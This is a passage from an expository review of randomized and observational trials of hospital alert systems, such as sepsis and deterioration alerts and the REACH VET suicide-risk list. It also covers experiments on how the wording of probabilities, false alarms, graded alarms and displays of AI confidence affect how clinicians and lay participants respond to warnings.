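Deaths from sepsis are common enough for a trial to detect an effect on them. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It issued an alert if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. At first the software ran on all 45 wards without showing staff the alerts. About every two months, five more randomly chosen wards began showing them, a method called a stepped-wedge design.

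Alerts went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge them, record an assessment and consider treatment, according to NEJM Journal Watch. About 15% of patients on the wards with visible alerts set one off. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alerts for nearly three-quarters of these patients, according to Critical Care Reviews' trial summary. Within 12 hours, 14% of patients with alerts had received intravenous fluids, compared with 7% of similar patients on the silent wards.

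The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Within 90 days, 3.2% of screened patients and 3.1% of unscreened patients had died in hospital. After adjusting for the time period and differences between wards, Arabi and colleagues estimated that screening reduced deaths by 15% (95% interval 7% to 23%).

An adjustment can produce such a result legitimately. In a stepped-wedge trial, most unscreened patients come from the early months and most screened patients from the later ones, and in this case a pandemic began in between. The following invented figures show how screening could cut deaths by a fifth in both periods without changing the overall death rate:

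| | Unscreened patients | Deaths | Screened patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 9,000 | 270 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 24 (2.4%) |
| During the pandemic | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 9,000 | 288 (3.2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 310 (3.1%) | 10,000 | 312 (3.1%) |

The screened patients in SCREEN were sicker. On admission, 12% had Covid-19, compared with 5% of unscreened patients, and more had weakened immune systems. Some adjustment was therefore necessary, but the result depends on whether the statistical model correctly accounted for the pandemic's effects on very different wards.

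The effect may also have been smaller than 15%. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 deaths in the whole trial. But only about 330 more patients with visible alerts received early fluids, and about 370 more received new antibiotics, than would have at the rates seen with silent alerts. This extra treatment would have to be extraordinarily effective to prevent 140 deaths, unless the alerts also led staff to watch patients more closely.

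Other outcomes got worse. With screening, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency call for a cardiac arrest or similar crisis, 20% higher for starting dialysis or a similar treatment, and 30% higher for an infection with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* interprets these increases as signs of overtreatment. They could also have occurred because patients in the later months were sicker, but anyone who trusts the adjustment enough to accept the fall in deaths should also take the harms from the same analysis seriously.

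Sensible Medicine also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home and died before day 90 counted as a survivor, so the trial can't show whether screening kept more people alive for three months.

### Other randomized trials

Smaller trials leave the effect of sepsis alerts uncertain. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomized studies from before SCREEN, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies, with an interval that excluded zero. But many of those 18 can't have been randomized, since Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven randomized studies in any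 part of the hospital.

Both estimates are close to SCREEN's 15%, but in the four randomized studies that measured time to antibiotics, alerts led to treatment only about five minutes sooner on average. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, as research cited earlier suggests, five minutes would change it by about 0.3%. Either the alerts helped in some other way or most of the apparent benefit is due to chance or bias.

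Alerts about general deterioration have had some clearer successes. The CONCERN system estimates a patient's risk from nurses' behaviour, such as how often and when they check on the patient. It gives the whole care team an hourly score, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes as a way to make nurses' instincts visible. NEJM Journal Watch reports on a trial, with about 60,000 admissions, that randomly assigned the system to some of 74 hospital units. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unlike in SCREEN, the difference appears in the unadjusted death rates.

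*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports another trial, with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A model analyzed patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome.

#### A continuous display with no required response

Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, studied CoMET, a display that shows a patient's risk continuously instead of sending an alert when it reaches a threshold. CoMET combines heart and breathing signals with laboratory results and nurses' measurements. Every 15 minutes, it updates its estimate of the patient's risk as a multiple of the usual risk. The trial took place on an 85-bed heart ward at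 the University of Virginia.

In the trial protocol *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), nurses are asked to examine a patient whose score rises by two or more points within three hours, and to consider calling a doctor. The protocol doesn't require any treatment, so the doctor might order a blood culture or just look at the patient again in an hour. The team chose the two-point guideline with alert fatigue in mind, after calculating from past records that each nurse would see such a rise about once every three shifts. Research staff attended ward rounds to bring up the display and answer questions about it.

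The design avoids SCREEN's main difficulty. Every two months, the researchers randomly divided the rooms between the display and ordinary care, so patients with and without the display were in hospital at the same time. The main outcome was the number of hours without an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, over the first 21 days. One weakness is that the same nurses could care for patients in both kinds of room. The measured effect would be too small if nurses learned from the display to notice early signs of trouble in patients without it, and too large if the display drew them away from those patients.

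Keim-Malpass and colleagues cite a trial with more than 3,000 very small premature babies in which displaying a risk score based on heart rate reduced deaths by 20%. Adult heart patients can deteriorate in many more ways, so the result may not apply to them.

### Evidence without randomization

#### TREWS: patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, is often presented as the success story among AI advisors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where it replaced an older, rule-based pop-up. A five-hospital study by Adams and colleagues found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays among sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed quickly.

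This comparison is flawed because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Half of the patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and clinicians quickly confirm 80% of their alerts. The other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk of death, and clinicians quickly confirm only 20% of their alerts.

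| | Confirmed quickly | Not confirmed quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook symptoms | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Confusing symptoms | 100 patients, 20 deaths | 400 patients, 80 deaths |
| Death rate | 12% | 18% |

Confirming an alert appears to save 6 patients in 100, even though it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for whatever else made a case easy to recognize. A quick response may also reflect a well-staffed shift, which would help patients with or without the alert.

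*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a Korean study with the same weakness, followed 2,906 patients flagged by an AI system. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48% of them within 24 hours. Of these patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The clinicians' response determined which group each patient was in, so the alert may not have caused the difference. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial that would instead randomize the introduction of such a system in several Korean hospitals.

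#### COMPOSER: before and after

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER. If a patient's data look too different from the cases it was trained on, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, which reduces false alarms. Its alerts go to the nurse, who decides whether to tell a doctor. More than half of the time, nurses said they would do so immediately.

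During the five months with alerts, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without them, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives. But the death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model's prediction that deaths would have risen. The rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse said they would tell a doctor, but those patients probably looked the most ill. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis who set off an alert.

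A larger before-and-after study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals that introduced the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for a patient's risk of getting suddenly worse. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. Any other improvement in care over the same period would have contributed to the decrease.

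#### Stanford: patients on either side of a threshold

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied the same index at Stanford Hospital with a more convincing method. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. A patient whose highest score is 64.9 is much like one whose highest score is 65.1, but only the second sets off an alert. A sudden change in outcomes at 65 is therefore good evidence that the alert and the meeting made a difference.

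The analysis used about 950 patients with scores within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the share who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or needed the hospital's emergency team fell by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it included zero when the researchers also counted patients more than nine points away. They found no drop at the threshold in records from before the programme began. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero and very uncertain.

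Part of the improvement may come from a change in how patients got help. If the alert had already brought a doctor to the bedside, nurses would have less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient was no healthier. The estimated 7.5-point fall in transfers to intensive care is harder to explain this way, but on its own it could have been due to chance.

#### REACH VET: monthly outreach to veterans

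The VA introduced REACH VET, its monthly list of the patients at highest risk of suicide, everywhere at once, so there were no untreated sites to compare. Comparing patients before and after they were flagged would also have been misleading, because patients tend to enter the top 0.1% at a particularly bad time and many then improve without help. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore applied the model to older records to find patients it would have flagged in 2014 and 2015. The study also included patients just below the cutoff, in the next 0.2%, both in those years and after the program began.

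| Change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before to the six months after | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

By this calculation, the programme reduced the share with a recorded attempt by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points. That is a surprisingly large change for two basic characteristics, and it suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions, and more of them received a new safety plan, a written list of steps to take in a crisis.

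McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Of the flagged patients, 0.28% died by suicide within six months of being flagged, compared with 0.25% of similar patients before the programme. The estimate is uncertain enough that the programme could have reduced these deaths by nearly a fifth or increased them.

The VA's clinicians acted on the list more often over time, even though almost none of the flagged patients died by suicide within the month. In March 2017, clinicians acknowledged 51% of the flagged patients and the VA tried to contact 43%. By December 2018, these figures had risen to 91% and 86%.

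### Why an alert that is usually wrong can still help

The programmes with a high response have several things in common besides their predictions.

| Programme | Who responds | Number of alerts | First step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET | A coordinator, then the patient's clinician | About 47 patients a month per VA facility | Review the patient's care and get in touch | Clinicians acknowledged 91% |
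| COMPOSER | The patient's nurse | 1.65 a month per nurse | Decide whether to tell a doctor | Nurses answered 94% |
| SCREEN | The patient's nurse and doctor | 15% of patients had at least one | Assess the patient at the bedside | Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of patients |
| Vanderbilt pop-up | The clinician seeing the patient | About 4 per clinician in six months | Decide whether to screen | Clinicians chose to screen in 42% of visits |

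In all four, the first step takes little time, which keeps the action threshold low. A nurse who looks at a patient and finds nothing wrong has lost only a few minutes. In Stanford's own tests, about four in five deterioration alerts at the chosen threshold were false. That rate would be intolerable if each alert sent a patient to intensive care, but it is acceptable when an alert leads to a short meeting. After this first step, the clinician has better information than the model used and can stop there or go further.

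A minor first response to an alert can still lead to more burdensome ones. In SCREEN, 81% of patients with visible alerts received new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72% of those with silent alerts. If staff feel obliged to treat everyone the software flags, each false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment, so the threshold for alerting should be much higher.

Each programme also makes a particular person responsible for responding. Any clinician who opened the record could have noticed Vanderbilt's passive icon, but nobody had to answer it. A pop-up makes one person respond by blocking their work. REACH VET requires a response without interrupting anyone, because a coordinator follows up with the clinician and staff record what they did. Such follow-up suits a 30-day risk better than one that could become an emergency within hours.

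The value of a defined action is less certain. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of health professionals' views, found that staff valued predictions more when an alert came with specific interventions. The nurses' suicide alert included no way to request an assessment, so even a correct warning could be useless. But Stanford's checklist prescribed no treatment, and a doctor who sees CONCERN's hourly score still has to work out what is wrong. It may be enough for an alert to tell people what to check first.

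These features usually come together, so the studies can't show which of them matters. The Vanderbilt trial is the exception, because it changed only the interruption. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that TREWS and the Epic Sepsis Model also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospitals. A simple way to test one feature at a time would be to add a checklist to a random half of a hospital's existing alerts.

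The small number of alerts may matter as much as any of these features. A nurse who gets fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month can take each one seriously, but may also get alerts about falls, drug interactions and deterioration. The total can keep rising even if each team that designs an alert keeps its own numbers low, so a hospital has to set a limit for all its alerts together.

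## Experiments on wording, numbers and false alarms

A controlled experiment can change one feature of an alert, such as writing "3 in 100" instead of "3%", and measure how people's understanding or decisions differ, whereas hospital trials usually change several features at once. But most experiments use lay participants, imaginary stakes and fairly common events, so a finding about a 20% risk may not hold for a risk of 0.05%.

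### Working out what a warning means

Most doctors can't calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) even when they have all the figures they need. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) tested 30 physicians and 56 students on eight problems that stated a disease's base rate and a test's sensitivity and specificity as percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants got it wrong, often feeling sure of their answer. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

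People do better with natural frequencies, which describe one group and split it into smaller groups. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) tested 329 medical and psychology students with an example in which 10 of 1,000 people have a virus. Of those 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without the virus. The PPV, the chance that someone who tests positive has the virus, is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Only 36% of the students got this right, and the most common mistake was to give the sensitivity instead. Even fewer, 22%, got it right when the same facts came as odds ("10 to 990") and a likelihood ratio ("increases eightfold").

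The order reversed when the students had to work out the chance of infection after two positive tests in a row. More were correct with odds (11%) than with natural frequencies (5%), because odds only required them to multiply by eight again.

Natural frequencies have a larger advantage over percentages. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Training can raise the rate much further. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could interpret a positive mammogram from percentages, and 87% could after learning to translate percentages into natural frequencies.

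The wording around the numbers matters too. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. One problem described a screening test for Down syndrome, which affects 15 of every 10,000 pregnancies. The test is positive in 12 of those 15 and in 799 of the other 9,985, so its PPV is about 1.5%. The standard version says that "799 out of every 9985 of such women" test positive. The improved version introduces them with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the two groups should be added together. Natural frequencies beat probabilities only with the improved wording.

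An AI advisor can avoid this problem by calculating the positive predictive value (PPV) itself and displaying it. These experiments are a good reason not to expect overseers to work out the PPV from sensitivity and specificity.

### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

Once the PPV is on the screen, writing it as "3%" or "3 in 100" makes little difference. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on how lay people respond to health probabilities. Of six comparisons between percentages and rates such as "3 in 100", five found no difference in how large the risk seemed, and the sixth had also changed the layout. The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found contradictory evidence on which format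 people remember better.

A frequency does have one advantage, because the writer has to say what is being counted. In 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it meant rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, but it means rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. A percentage can be just as clear if the writer gives the same information. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer by an international group of experts, recommends stating the group of people and the time period along with the number.

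Percentages are harder to use when they are very small. In 1997, Schwartz and colleagues asked women in the United States to convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage, and only about a fifth gave the right answer, 0.1%. Extra decimal places also make a percentage harder to remember, according to the companion review. For a patient flagged by REACH VET, "54 in 100,000 patients like this one die by suicide within 30 days" is probably easier to grasp than "0.054%".

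The format "1 in 1,850" is shorter, but it makes risks seem larger. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) reports that people judge 1 in 12, for example, to be more likely than 3 in 36, although the two are equal. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014) reports five attempts to replicate this effect, three of which found nothing statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all five with earlier experiments (1,131 participants in total), they found a real but modest effect of 0.42 standard deviations. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible. Ancker and colleagues also found at least moderate evidence that "1 in X" changes what people do or intend to do, which is true of very few formats.

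Changing denominators also make it harder for an overseer to compare cases. A patient with a 1 in 200 risk is in less danger than one with a 1 in 50 risk, even though 200 is the larger number. Calculations are easier when the denominators match, as in 5 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000. People may also pay too much attention to the numerator. In an experiment by Yamagishi, participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Later experiments on denominators have had mixed results.

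A picture can make a risk seem larger or smaller. According to Ancker and colleagues, a risk seems smaller when a grid shows 4 coloured figures among 96 white ones than when it is written as "4 in 100", and larger when the picture leaves out the 96 white figures. The full grid is less misleading, but for a risk of 1 in 1,850 it would need 1,850 figures.

### Words and numbers

Words such as "unlikely" are a poor way to state a small probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) tested how lay people understand the IPCC's terms in 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according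 to Fordham University. Adding the numbers to the words helped most with the most extreme terms, where it doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions.

If people pull extreme terms towards the middle, they will overestimate rare events described in words. Experiments on the side effects of medicines show this. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. Twelve high-quality findings in Ancker and colleagues' review show that people consider side effects more likely, more worrying or both when they read the official terms instead of the matching numbers. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people gave higher and less accurate estimates when they saw only words than when they saw words and numbers. The format explained about a third of the variation in their estimates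 that other factors did not account for, and the difference was greatest for low probabilities.

Even if everyone understood the official terms, they would be too broad for rare disasters. "Very unlikely" covers both 9% and 0.01%. An overseer whose threshold for acting is 0.5% should act on the first but not the second.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared probabilities expressed in words, in numbers, and in both, with 1,202 participants. Both formats that included numbers produced better agreement with the intended meaning than words alone, and both helped people distinguish low probabilities from high ones. An advisor that uses a label such as "elevated risk" should therefore always put the number beside it.

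### Relative risks and longer time horizons

A rare danger sounds much more serious when it is described by its relative risk than by its absolute risk. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies of how people compare probabilities, and found that "cuts the risk in half" influences people more than "reduces risk by 2%". REACH VET's flagged patients, for example, had about 19 times the suicide rate of other patients, but their risk over a month was only about 54 in 100,000. A clinician who saw only "19 times the usual risk" could easily imagine a probability of 20% or more. The ratio is still useful for deciding which patient to call first, as long as the absolute risks appear with it.

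Lengthening the time horizon has a similar effect. In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ends in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. They gave others the mathematically equivalent risks over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips: a 1% chance of being killed and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

| | Risk per trip | Risk over 50 years |
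|---|---|---|
| Expected to wear a seat belt more often | under 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or airbags | 54% | 78% |

These are answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show that anyone wore a seat belt more often. In 2006, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found a similar effect for floods: people saw more danger in a risk stated for a period of decades than in the same risk stated for one year. There is little other research. Ancker and colleagues' review contains only one finding on how the length of the period affects the perceived size of a health risk. That finding compares lifetime risk with ten-year risk, so the longer period also had a larger number.

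An advisor could exploit this effect by choosing whichever time horizon produces the response its designers want, instead of the period over which the precaution works. For a habit such as wearing a seat belt, that period is a lifetime.

### Ranges

Many designers fear that users will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source, and a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. These figures were estimates of present facts, so people may respond differently to a range around the probability of a future disaster.

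Experiments on showing the uncertainty in a probability have had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons of a single figure with a range or a similar display. In five, the risk seemed larger or more worrying when people saw the uncertainty, and in the other seven it made no difference. Someone who reads "between 0.5% and 5%" may remember the 5%.

In the simple model of the action threshold, a range shouldn't change the decision, because the average value of acting depends only on the average probability. If that average is 2%, the overseer should do the same thing whether the range is 1.9% to 2.1% or 0.5% to 5%. The range matters when the overseer can wait or order another test, since a wide range means more information could change the decision. An advisor should therefore give its best single estimate and the range and, if possible, name a test that would narrow the range.

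### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to an alarm system, which he called compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, as when a nurse goes to a patient because of a sepsis alert. Reliance is taking no precautions when the alarm is silent, as when a nurse skips a routine check because there has been no alert.

In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right (the PPV) and reliance on how often silence is right (the negative predictive value), so false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses only reliance. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students who had to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People who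 no longer trusted the alarm also checked the gauges more when it was silent, which took attention away from the moving target. False alarms therefore hurt overall performance more than misses did.

Experience is even more lopsided when events are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the suicide model raises 59 alarms, 49 of them false, and misses 10 deaths among the 941 patients for whom it raises no alarm. A clinician who judges by experience finds that the alarms are wrong 83% of the time and the silences only 1% of the time. The clinician will probably comply too little with the alarms and rely too much on the silences, even though the model misses half of the deaths.

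In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were correct, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. Probability matching is a bad strategy for rare disasters. If 5% of alarms are correct and the overseer answers a random 5% of them, 95% of the correct alarms get no response on average. If the action threshold is below 5%, the overseer should answer every alarm.

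A 2007 synthesis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. This figure is sometimes used as a minimum standard for alarms, but it measures overall accuracy in experiments where events were frequent. An advisor on suicide or sepsis can be right in 95% of all cases but in only 5% of its warnings, so overseers can't use the 70% rule to decide whether it is worth having.

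False alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied 495 alerts of possible mid-air collisions at US air traffic control centres, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring more of the real ones or responding more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often begun to fix the problem before the alert. An overseer with no independent view of the danger can't tell true alarms from false ones this way.

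### Graded alarms and stated probabilities

An ordinary alarm sounds the same for a 3% risk as for a 60% risk. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which has several levels for how probable the event is. They tested one version with colours and another with a synthetic voice. Participants steered a marker on a screen while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks, and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

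Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms in 2014, again while participants did another task. With graded alarms, participants reported more trust, complied more and did better on both tasks. In some conditions, they could also check an alarm against the underlying data. This improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but checking took so much time with ordinary alarms that performance on the other task fell, which did not happen with graded alarms.

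Suppose the 59 suicide alarms in the earlier example were split into an upper level of 9 alarms, 5 of them correct, and a lower level of 50 alarms, 5 of them correct. The model would be no more accurate, but clinicians would know that patients in the upper level have a 56% risk and those in the lower level a 10% risk. However, they might ignore the lower level, which contains half of the deaths the model can detect. Each level therefore needs its own probability and suggested response, such as a full assessment for the upper level and a phone call for the lower one. Using two levels helps less if the model almost never produces a high probability, because the upper level then stays nearly empty.

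#### Salting the roads

A stated probability is the most finely graded warning possible. In 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn compared giving probabilities with the more obvious remedy of reducing false alarms. Participants decided on each of a series of imaginary winter nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid, which gave some groups more false alarms than others.

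Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. A low rate can be harmful because an aid that avoids false alarms won't recommend salting on some nights when it would be worthwhile. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. One likely reason is that someone who salts the roads at a 30% chance of frost and wakes to a mild morning has no reason to think the forecast was wrong.

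This is the best laboratory evidence that stated probabilities can reduce the effect of false alarms, but the setting was more favorable than most. Freezing nights were frequent enough for participants to learn from them, and the costs were clear and monetary. Tornado warnings are a harder test because real families decide whether to shelter.

### When an AI shows its confidence

An AI can state how likely its answer is to be right. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to predict facts such as whether a student would pass a course. Participants who saw an AI's prediction did much better than those with no help. Those who also saw a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty did slightly better than those who saw only the prediction, and their own confidence better predicted whether they were right.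 In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display used a needle or a set of dots, or whether it gave a single estimate or a spread.

The improvement was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The uncertainty estimates were better than a real system could provide, because the researchers checked and calibrated them against the correct answers. Each of the two possible outcomes was correct in half the trials, so the experiment didn't involve rare events.

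#### Percentages against frequencies

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether the format of an AI's confidence affects how people use it. Fifty people without medical training looked at 15 photographs of skin, 3 of which showed cancer. They judged each photograph, saw the AI's answer and then made a final judgement. One group saw no confidence estimate, another saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency: in 100 samples like this one, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would actually be benign.

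When people disagreed with the AI, they should have been more willing to switch to its answer if its confidence was high. Only the frequency group did this. But the frequencies didn't protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong and a participant's first answer had been right, the participant often switched anyway:

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 8 of 18 (44%) |
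| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. With about a dozen people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

The frequency display's advantage may come from larger differences between the numbers shown rather than from the frequency format. To get the last number, Cao and colleagues multiplied the 100 samples by the AI's confidence twice, so 72% confidence became about 51 correct answers. If confidence falls from 90% to 60%, this number falls from 81 to 36, a much larger drop than the percentage groups saw. A fairer experiment would compare "72%" with "right in 72 of 100 cases like this".

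The participants were also far more cautious than clinicians who receive many alerts. Although they had learned that only about 20% of cases were cancer, their first answer was "cancer" 59% of the time. They caught 79% of the cancers this way but recognized only 47% of the harmless moles. Calling a mole cancer had no consequences for them, whereas each false alarm in a hospital takes up somebody's time.

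#### Newer experiments

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people consistently noticed an AI's confidence, but seeing it did not always improve their decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants first worked with an AI's suggestions alone and then saw its confidence as well. They became more likely to follow the suggestions that were right and less likely to follow those that were wrong. Groups that received explanations or feedback from other people showed little change, so practice alone is unlikely to account for the improvement.

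*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a trade-off instead. Its participants solved visual reasoning puzzles with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations written by a language model. But the group shown probabilities also agreed with fewer of the AI's correct answers, 76% compared with 84%. Overall accuracy was about the same whether participants saw probabilities, explanations or the prediction alone.

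Confidence displays also change how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. The kind of explanation they saw made no difference. An overconfident AI could therefore make its overseer overconfident too.

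More detail about uncertainty can even discourage people from checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking it for each token (a word or part of a word) made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking it for each relation stated in the answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, as if they treated the AI's doubts as a substitute for an independent check. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decisions. For a rare-event warning, giving one clear probability is probably safer than marking uncertainty word by word.

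### Rare and severe events

The rarest events in these experiments appear in questionnaires and word problems, where nobody has to live with the warnings.

| Experiment | Event | How common it was | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and colleagues | Death in a car accident | 1 in 3.5 million trips | Stated their intentions |
| Sirota and colleagues | Down syndrome | 15 in 10,000 pregnancies | Calculated a PPV |
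| Schulz and colleagues | Viral infection | 1 in 100 people | Calculated a PPV |
| Cao and colleagues | Skin cancer | 1 in 5 photographs | Judged 15 cases with an AI |
| Marusich and colleagues | Outcomes such as passing a course | 1 in 2 trials | Judged 40 cases, most with an AI |

Some evidence supports the findings on natural frequencies, time horizons and verbal labels at low probabilities. The evidence for the benefits of graded alarms and of showing an AI's confidence comes from tasks with frequent events, because researchers need many events in a short session to measure how people respond.

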